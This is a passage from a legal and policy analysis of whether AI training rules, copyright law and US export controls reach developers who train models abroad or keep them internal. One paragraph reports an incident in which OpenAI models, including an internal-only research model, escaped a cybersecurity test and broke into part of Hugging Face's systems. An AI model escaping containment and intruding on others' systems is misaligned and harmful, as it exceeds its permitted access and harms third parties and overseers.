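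New York's legislature addressed part of this problem in the RAISE Act itself. The version it passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. Later amendments mainly brought the Act's definitions and duties closer to California's. A law with that geographic limit covers a model trained in Malaysia if New Yorkers can use it, and probably also if its developer's New York office uses it privately. It doesn't cover a model with no connection to the state, so a court need not decide whether the legislature exceeded its authority.

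These limits matter less than they might, because most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California or have large offices in New York, so those states' courts can reach them wherever they train.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal government would have more power to regulate models trained abroad. The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to, and sets no requirement for where the training takes place. Because the bill's size tests include affiliates, a foreign group could not avoid the stricter tiers by selling to Americans through a small subsidiary.

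In American law, "foreign commerce" means trade between the United States and other countries, so the bill presumably would not cover a model that a French company trained in France and sold only to French customers. The phrase also may not be enough to apply the bill abroad, because the Supreme Court presumes that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce was not clear enough.

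The government could still require a foreign developer to publish a report when it offers a model to Americans, since that duty concerns conduct in the United States. A suspension of training at a data centre in Malaysia would be much easier to challenge. If Congress wants the Secretary of Commerce to have that power, it would be safer for the Act to state plainly that it applies to training abroad.

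Federal courts also have wider power over foreign defendants than state courts. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not limit the federal government in the same way it limits state courts. Even so, collecting on a judgment against a company is harder than winning it.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule based on market access is weakest when a developer trains a model abroad and keeps it for its own use. Developers commonly keep a model internal for at least some time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company might also keep a model permanently and use it to design better ones.

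A model that a company uses only internally can still harm outsiders. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites this finding and argues that the AI Act may cover models that companies never release. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that help create their successors, since companies often use these internally.

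Pistillo makes the fullest case for coverage. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software that lets people or other programs use it. Its rules apply to anyone who puts a system "into service" in the EU, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. If the Singapore company kept its model private but let engineers at a new Berlin office use it, the company would arguably have put a system into service in the EU. The Berlin office would also be a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority.

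The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use what their systems produce. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff. On this reading, the Act would apply even if those staff worked only with the results and never used the system itself.

Covering the system alone would change little, because the duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents apply to the model. Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, to cover models used internally. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Useful internal models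 are mostly part of such a system, so most would be covered.

There are several objections:

- **The definition of a general-purpose model.** Article 3(63) leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
- **The internal-use sentence in recital 97.** The same recital removes the duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
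- **The science and testing exclusions.** These are the exemptions described earlier, in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), for purely scientific models and for work done before release. Lawyers in Constantin's account say that this kind of exemption puts the agent incidents out of reach.

Pistillo reads both exclusions narrowly. On this view, the testing exclusion ends when the company starts using the model, even if only its own staff have access. The science exclusion does not cover research aimed at a product, which recital 25 treats separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, where "scientific" research means controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers build to study how models fail. A large system that helps a company develop its next commercial model would not qualify. However, the EU's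 data protection law describes scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work.

The case for covering a model that a company never intends to sell still looks weak. Its main support is recital 97, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override one. Pistillo relies on that principle to reject a broad reading of a different recital. The researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around market entry, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. The best argument for coverage is that, in practice, an Act that excluded internal models could cover a company's weaker public models but miss its most capable one.

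The case is stronger if the company plans to release the model later, because the Commission can rely on its view that the duties begin with the training run. It is also stronger if the company's commercial products depend on the model's work, because the recital's exclusion for purely internal processes may not apply then. Only the Court of Justice can settle these points. If the Singapore company used the model entirely in Asia and sent none of the model's output to Europe, the EU would have no clear ground for applying the Act, even on Pistillo's reading.

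American law deals with internal use more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) still identifies unclear scope as one of three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight in both the United States and the EU.

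An authority must also learn that the model exists. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must say in their reports on covered models how they plan to use other AI models in further development. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But a foreign developer with no European business may have no covered model to report on and no employee willing to talk.

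### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of people from the internet and built a facial recognition service that it sells to police forces. European data protection law applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe, even if they have no customers there. Regulators in five countries fined Clearview under this law.

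| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued breaches |

The fines in euros total nearly €96 million, not counting the possible Dutch addition. Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. It said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who might face consequences if they travelled to Europe.

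Clearview appealed against the British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled it, reasoning that the company served foreign police and security agencies, whose activities were outside the scope of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion did not protect a private company merely because its customers were foreign governments. It also held that "monitoring" could include automatically collecting and sorting people's images for possible later use, and that the law covered Clearview's work even if its customers did the actual monitoring. The case then went back to the lower tribunal for a decision on the rest of the appeal.

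The regulator had therefore won the argument about jurisdiction more than three years after imposing the fine, but had still collected nothing. Even after a final victory, collection would not be easy, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and the model law that most US states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines.

Clearview was much more vulnerable at home than in Europe, where regulators had nothing to seize. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. In March 2025 a federal court in Chicago approved a settlement of other claims. Because Clearview did not have enough cash to pay the people affected, the settlement gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million.

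The case also shows the limits of threatening market access. Clearview had already given up European customers, so Europe had little more to withhold, but the company still had Europeans' photographs. A developer's departure is a success for an AI law meant to keep unsafe products away from a country's residents, but not necessarily for one meant to prevent dangerous training anywhere, since the developer may carry on after it leaves.

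### Which foreign developers are within reach

A company with property in the EU is the easiest to punish. Under the EU's treaties, national courts enforce fines that the Commission imposes, and they can order the seizure of bank accounts, property and shares in local subsidiaries. Local staff can receive legal documents and answer questions. The company may also want to hire more people or win government contracts in the EU, which gives it a reason to comply.

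A regulator can get a foreign company to change its service without seizing property, because the company may want to keep its customers in that country. In March 2023, before OpenAI had an office in the EU, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

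The same authority had less influence over DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had published its model weights, which Italians could still download and run without the company's service.

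An anonymous foreign publisher would have even less to lose, because it might have no European assets and no revenue. If it published the weights as a hobby, the AI Act might not cover it. An authority could ask Hugging Face to remove the file, since the company has an office in Paris, or act against European businesses that used the model unlawfully. But the authority could not fine a publisher it had not identified, and copies of the file would remain in circulation.

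## Copyright claims over training abroad

Most AI laws are too new for courts to have decided whether a developer can avoid them by training in another country. Courts have already considered this question under copyright law, which is much older. Developers copy works to train on them, and copyright law treats each copy as an act in a particular country.

### Why the place of copying matters

Under the Berne Convention of 1886, a photographer in Leeds automatically has copyright in nearly all of the more than 180 member countries. But she has a separate right in each country, and each country's law governs only what people do there. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, for example, gives her the exclusive right to copy her photographs "in the United Kingdom".

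A developer copies works at several stages. It downloads them to a server, makes more copies while sorting and cleaning them, and loads them into the chips' memory during the training run. All of this can happen in one data centre in a country the developer chooses. The finished model is a separate file that may be moved to other countries, and its answers may reach users anywhere.

| Subject of the claim | Copyright law that applies | Effect of training abroad |
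|---|---|---|
| Collecting works and training on them | That of the country where the copying happens | Defeats a claim under the home country's law |
| Importing or storing the finished model | That of the country where the file arrives | None, if the model counts as a copy of the works |
| Answers that repeat a work | Usually that of the country where users receive them | None |

A developer that trains abroad therefore exchanges one country's copyright law for another's, and gains only if the other law is more lenient. It may still be sued in its home courts. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in a case about replica *Star Wars* helmets, that English courts can hear a claim under American copyright law against a defendant in England.

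### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, an American company that licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in January 2023. It alleged that Stability had trained the image model Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. It also sued over the model's outputs, some of which included distorted versions of Getty's watermarks.

Stability replied that training had taken place outside the UK, so it could not have infringed the British rights on which Getty was suing, according to Decision Marketing's *Creative industry AI fightback sinks into 'murky waters'*. In December 2023 the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, refused to dismiss the training claim without a trial because evidence of work done in Britain might still emerge. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty later accepted that it had no evidence of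 training in the UK and abandoned the claim, along with its claims over copyright in the outputs and over its database.

According to the model's public documentation, training took 150,000 A100 chip-hours in an Amazon data centre in the eastern United States. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, below the EU's 10²³ indicator for a general-purpose model. Stability was protected against a copyright claim because of where the run took place, not because it was small.

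Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. British law prohibits importing or trading in an "infringing copy" of a work, which normally means goods such as pirated books. An article made abroad counts if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, so Stability was liable for importing them.

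In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, handed down on 4 November 2025, the High Court rejected that argument. The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" could be intangible, so a downloaded file could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store any of Getty's photographs. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* quotes her finding that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of them.

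Getty's reading has some support in the statute, whose test is whether making the article would have infringed copyright. The judge's reading gives more weight to the word "copy". An engineer who unlawfully photocopies a manual while designing a pump infringes copyright, but the pump is not a copy of the manual. On the evidence before the court, the weights contain no photographs and so are more like the pump than the photocopy.

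The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, noting the point's "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty taking the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

World IP Review noted during the trial that a win for Getty might stop companies from bringing into the UK any model trained abroad on British copyright works without permission. The restriction would cover only importers and traders who know, or have reason to believe, that they are dealing with an infringing copy. It might not apply if the model stays on an American server and British users access it over the internet. It would also exempt imports for "private and domestic use", so someone who downloads the model to experiment at home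 would probably not infringe by importing it.

The judge did not decide whether training in the UK without a licence is lawful, and Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she had this recorded in her order. She also did not find that Stability's training was lawful where it took place. Getty is suing Stability separately in California, where American law will govern that question.

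Unless the Court of Appeal disagrees, the judgment means that a company can train a model abroad and distribute it in Britain without infringing British copyright, as long as the model contains no copies. Getty found it expensive even to establish where the training took place. It told BusinessCloud that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one developer, and asked governments for stronger transparency rules.

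### Courts that look inside the model

A week after the British judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs nearly word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learned patterns from the training data as a whole and did not store particular texts.

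The court held that the models contained the lyrics. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the matches to be a coincidence. It did not matter that the models held them as numbers spread across many parameters, because a user could recover them with a request. EU law's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. The court held that this exception covers copies made for the analysis, but not a lasting copy of a song inside the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the infringing answers, rejecting the argument that the users were responsible.

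The two decisions rest on different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. The British judge had evidence that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs, while the German court had examples of lyrics that the models had reproduced. A British court might treat a model that had memorised whole songs as an infringing copy, and a German court might find that a particular image model contained no copies.

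Under the German reasoning, copyright owners can avoid the problem that defeated Getty's training claim. If a model contains a song, a company that stores the model on a server in Germany makes a copy there, wherever the training took place. The owner still has to show that the model contains the song, but can do so by prompting it, without the developer's internal records. This only helps owners whose works the model has memorised. Users cannot recover passages of most works from a model, so the owners of those works would still depend on the law of the country where the developer copied them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

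*Like Company v Google* is a related case before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says Google used articles from its websites to train the Gemini models and to produce the chatbot's answers. It relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises the advice Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave on 3 November 2026. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles at issue and training is not an "online use" of them. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. The exception does not apply when the copyright owner has opted out, which for online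 works requires a notice that software can read.

The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as involving acts of reproduction, which the exception permits. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training is not reproduction, because it records statistical patterns rather than the protected wording. On either view, a developer could lawfully train on most published works in the EU, but an opt-out matters only if training involves copying. Szpunar also considers whether EU law can protect against training outside the Union, but he treats this as one of several hypothetical questions and describes some of his views on them as provisional.

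He thinks EU law can apply to a chatbot's answers without breaching the territorial principle. An answer may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read it. Like Company may fail the second test. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

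The Court is now deliberating, and the Advocate General's advice does not bind it. If the Court follows that advice, it will leave the status of training abroad for another case. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the Court to be cautious and called the facts "murky".

### Recital 106

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs. The article does not mention where training takes place, but Recital 106, in the Act's introduction, applies the duty to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it did the copying. The recital's stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

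Suppose a developer in Singapore copies a French newspaper's website and trains a model on it there. The newspaper has opted out, but Singapore's law permits the copying. EU copyright law does not cover what happened in Singapore, so the newspaper has no claim under it for the training. But under recital 106, the developer would have had to leave the website out of the training data to sell the model in the EU.

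Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, identifies a conflict between this rule and the territorial nature of copyright. Critics argue that the recital indirectly extends EU copyright law to foreign countries. They can also point to the wording of Article 53, since a developer that copies a work in Singapore breaks no EU copyright rule and could claim to comply with EU copyright law while ignoring the opt-out. If Article 53 creates no duty in that case, the recital cannot add one. Preiss (2025), in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, reports a warning that this could leave a gap where nobody can enforce the rules.

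The recital's defenders can answer that the EU is setting a condition for selling a product, as it does for many imports. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the EU could keep a cosmetic off its market if the maker relied on animal tests abroad to prove it safe. That did not prohibit animal testing in other countries. Article 53 also specifically mentions opt-outs, and that part would have little effect on foreign developers if they could avoid it by training at home. The defenders seem to have the better argument, but *Like Company* will not settle the point, because the case does not concern the interpretation of the AI Act.

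Even if the recital is effective, it would not give the French newspaper damages. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether providers have met their obligations without examining the training data work by work. A developer with a good policy might still miss the newspaper's opt-out. The newspaper could complain to the Office, but would probably need a separate copyright claim to get damages.

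Some European officials want to go further than the AI Act by making training itself subject to EU copyright law. In January 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model available in the EU, regardless of where its developer trained it. ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models* describes a study by the French government's copyright advisers on which country's law should apply to models sold in the EU.

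### British policy on models trained overseas

The British government said in a December 2024 consultation that it wanted developers that operate in the UK to respect British copyright law even if they train elsewhere. It preferred a new exception for commercial training that would let copyright owners opt out. Many writers, musicians and publishers objected.

In January 2025 the House of Lords voted for an amendment from Baroness Kidron, a film-maker and campaigner. It would have required the government to make regulations that held developers with links to the UK to British copyright law, wherever they did the copying. The House of Commons removed the amendment. After months of argument between the two houses, Parliament settled for requiring the government to publish a report on copyright and AI.

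The government published the report in March 2026 and no longer preferred the opt-out exception. The report did not change the law, so British copyright still did not apply to copying on foreign servers. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) drew the same conclusion from *Getty* later that month.

The UK has a strict rule for developers that train there and almost no rule for those that train abroad. Its copyright exception for text and data mining, introduced in 2014, covers only non-commercial research. A British start-up that trains a commercial model in Manchester risks a copyright claim that a competitor using a data centre in Virginia does not face under British law, even if both sell to the same British customers.

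### Whether strict rules drive training elsewhere

AI companies often warn that a country with strict copyright rules will lose its AI industry. In May 2025 Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had recently left a senior post at Meta, said that if Britain alone required developers to get permission, it would basically kill its AI industry overnight. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that restrictive countries lose the chance to develop models that understand their own culture and language. Both are making predictions and have an interest in the outcome, and neither identifies a company that moved. Biga also considers the EU's opt-out system balanced and without major barriers for developers, which gives little reason to think that companies need to leave.

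Countries with different rules offer a rough comparison.

| Place | Copying for commercial training | Can copyright owners opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed since 2019, unless it unreasonably harms the owner's interests | No general right |
| Singapore | Allowed since 2021 for computer analysis, with lawful access | No, and contracts cannot override the exception |
| EU | Allowed under the 2019 directive, with lawful access | Yes |
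| United States | Depends on "fair use", which courts decide case by case | No general right |
| United Kingdom | No specific exception for commercial use | Developers generally need permission |

Copyright does not seem to be the main influence on where companies train. If it were, Japan and Singapore should have attracted many of the largest training runs, but the leading developers are in the United States and China. The United States is not especially safe from copyright claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, after a judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright cases that month. No leading American developer is known to have moved its training to Japan or Singapore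 in response to the lawsuits.

This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because countries also differ in their supply of chips, investors and engineers, which could hide the influence of copyright. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where researchers needed copyright owners' consent. That is better evidence than a company's warning, but it concerns how much of this research academics did and doesn't show that anyone moved.

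A company can also train its models abroad without moving its office, since a London company can rent machines in Virginia. Stability's chief executive put the computing cost of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. The risk of a copyright claim could easily justify training abroad, and outsiders would seldom learn the reason. Nothing made public in the Getty case shows that Stability chose American machines to avoid British copyright.

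Strict rules on domestic training therefore probably shift some computing abroad, particularly from the UK, because a developer can avoid the UK rule by training elsewhere and still sell its model in the UK. The incentive is weaker in the EU, because a developer that trains in Japan must still respect European opt-outs under recital 106 if it wants to sell in the EU, and German courts may find that its model contains copies of protected works. There is much less reason to think that strict rules drive out whole companies.

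## Whether firms can and do move training abroad

A company that wants to avoid a training law can run its training computation abroad, move the whole company, or stop serving the market where the law applies. These options differ greatly in cost and in what the home government can still act against.

| Move | What has to go abroad | What stays within the home country's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the computation | Training data and software, sent to rented chips and power | The company, its staff, its bank accounts and its home customers |
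| Moving the company | Managers, researchers, ownership, money and weights, plus chips or new contracts for them | Home customers, and any investors, suppliers and equipment left behind |
| Leaving a market | Nothing | Any remaining local property, and copies of weights already published |

The cheapest way to move training abroad is to move only the computation. The company rents chips in a foreign data centre, which supplies the electricity and cooling, and its engineers run the job from their usual desks. A trillion-parameter model is a file of about 2 terabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Twenty trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, take 18 hours.

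At the rental price used earlier, $50 an hour for eight B200 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million. It would occupy roughly 14,000 chips for three months and draw nearly 30 megawatts, which a large commercial data centre can supply. If foreign chips cost 10% more, moving the run would add $19 million. A leading developer could afford that, but California's maximum fine for one violation is only $1 million. A Californian company would also still be subject to the state's law if it trained abroad.

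Moving the company is much harder. If an American firm re-registers in another country and its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, US law generally still taxes the parent as a US company, unless the group does a substantial part of its business in the new country. If the firm sold its models and patents to a foreign company, it would owe 21% federal tax on the gain. The firm would also have to persuade its researchers to emigrate.

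### Chinese companies in South-East Asia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that large Chinese technology companies were training their models in South-East Asia. According to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), the companies included Alibaba and ByteDance and used servers with NVIDIA's H20 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China that April.

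Chinese firms that moved training abroad did so to obtain chips, and there is no sign that they were escaping safety duties. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so a provider can't avoid them by training in Malaysia. DeepSeek's behaviour fits this explanation. It had stockpiled NVIDIA chips before the American restrictions, and the Financial Times reported that it kept training in China.

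Renting the chips was generally lawful, because American export controls covered selling and shipping them, and a Chinese company that logged in to a computer in Malaysia was not importing any. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Representative Michael Lawler told Congress this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes exceptions in guidance from May 2025, under which an exporter might need a license if it knew that a model trained on its chips could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China.

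The move shows that large companies can transfer training abroad when they gain enough from it. Access to much better chips is a far stronger motive than saving the cost of a safety report, so the case does not establish that firms would move to avoid that cost. The Chinese government also kept most of its power over the companies, because their headquarters, most of their staff and their main market stayed in China.

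### The American response

The Biden administration tried to control where companies could build AI computing capacity through its "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which limited exports of chips to most countries and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, and over the next 18 months policy moved toward looser controls in some areas and tighter controls in others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain chips directly to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House. In June, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected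 misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The administration then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, which took effect on 19 November, intended to stop companies getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries. Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

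Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is:

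12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

That is about 330 B200 chips. At 40% utilisation they would perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit therefore allows Chinese customers to use ordinary cloud services and do small training runs. Data centres that operate as one system over a network count together, so a company cannot stay below the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

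Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or stop. Those that do neither face "future export restrictions" under the rule. Such restrictions could hurt a data centre in Malaysia even if it has no American property to seize, because it will need American chips again in a few years. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies.

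Early signs suggest the rule has disrupted the business. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The firm thinks Chinese companies may bring training back to China and use foreign data centres to run the finished models. Training would then continue in China instead of abroad.

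One gap is that export rules are poorly suited to chips that never leave the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported on 9 December that both the Biden and Trump administrations had allowed Chinese companies to use NVIDIA chips in American data centres.

Congress is likely to add to the rule through the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it within days. The article cites a former White House official who says the bill would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. An administration could not then drop the licence requirement on its own.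 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and that exporters would have to track the location or inventory of chips they sent abroad. Congress removed a related measure from the previous year's bill after NVIDIA lobbied against it.

The scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, gave these measures much of their momentum. American officials suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, which would be smuggling, unlike renting them out in Malaysia. A joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. In June, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean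 police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Other accounts describe a less orderly investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its investigation after the lawyer intervened. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The tracker found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed NVIDIA in criminal smuggling cases as a witness, not as their focus. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded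 in Congress that some of its chips had reached China but said the company had not known. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December about why his department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. Singapore and Malaysia have their own investigations.

### Whether an American company could leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop a leading developer from leaving, and probably would. The paper considers a company that wants to escape American leverage entirely. Such a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad, because it would remain exposed to pressure if it still used American cloud providers.

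The president could act without Congress. Taking controlled chips out of the country is an export even if the owner keeps them, and the president can change which exports need a license. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Violating either set of rules can lead to prison.

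The remote-access rule supports Redwood's claim about speed, since it took effect three days after officials made it public, before the comment period. But it doesn't require chip licenses for close allies such as Canada, so the government would need a new control to stop a company from shipping its chips there. Using IEEPA to stop an American company from moving to a friendly country would also be new. Courts have refused to allow tariffs under the Act, but Redwood argues that this step would be different because a tariff is a tax and this would be a prohibition. A court might still question whether there was a foreign threat.

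Redwood's assumption that moving the weights would be illegal is weaker. The rule abolished the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created, so the government would have to restore it or rely on IEEPA, which does not let the president restrict the export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights.

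A secret departure seems close to impossible, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and the banks, shippers and cloud companies that helped them would risk punishment. Redwood adds that smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Smuggling may be larger than that comparison suggests, since SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China, or 750,000 to a million chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. But those chips presumably went to many buyers, and none of them was watched as closely as OpenAI or Anthropic.

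The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood expects that the company would then lose its place among the leaders, because most of the big cloud companies' AI data centres are in the United States and the government could press chip makers to refuse new orders. International banks would also avoid a company under American sanctions. Redwood found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is, and the share abroad could grow. The diffusion rule would have required American companies to keep at least half of their computing power at home, but that rule is gone and nothing now prevents them from building more abroad. OpenAI, for example, has planned a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with local partners. A company with most of its chips abroad would find it easier to leave, although it would still need replacement chips from American suppliers.

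Political will is the hardest premise to test in advance. The Megaspeed affair shows that an administration may hold back for diplomatic reasons. According to Tang, President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Redwood answers that chip exports earn money for American companies, whereas a developer's departure would benefit almost nobody in the United States. This argument is persuasive, and the defence bill suggests that Congress would support a tough response.

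Redwood's argument is therefore strong when a whole company leaves suddenly, and it makes threats to leave less credible. It does not apply to an American company that trains some of its models in an allied country, which current rules mostly allow. It also would not hold for a smaller state such as Britain, which could not cut a departing company off from chips or the dollar.

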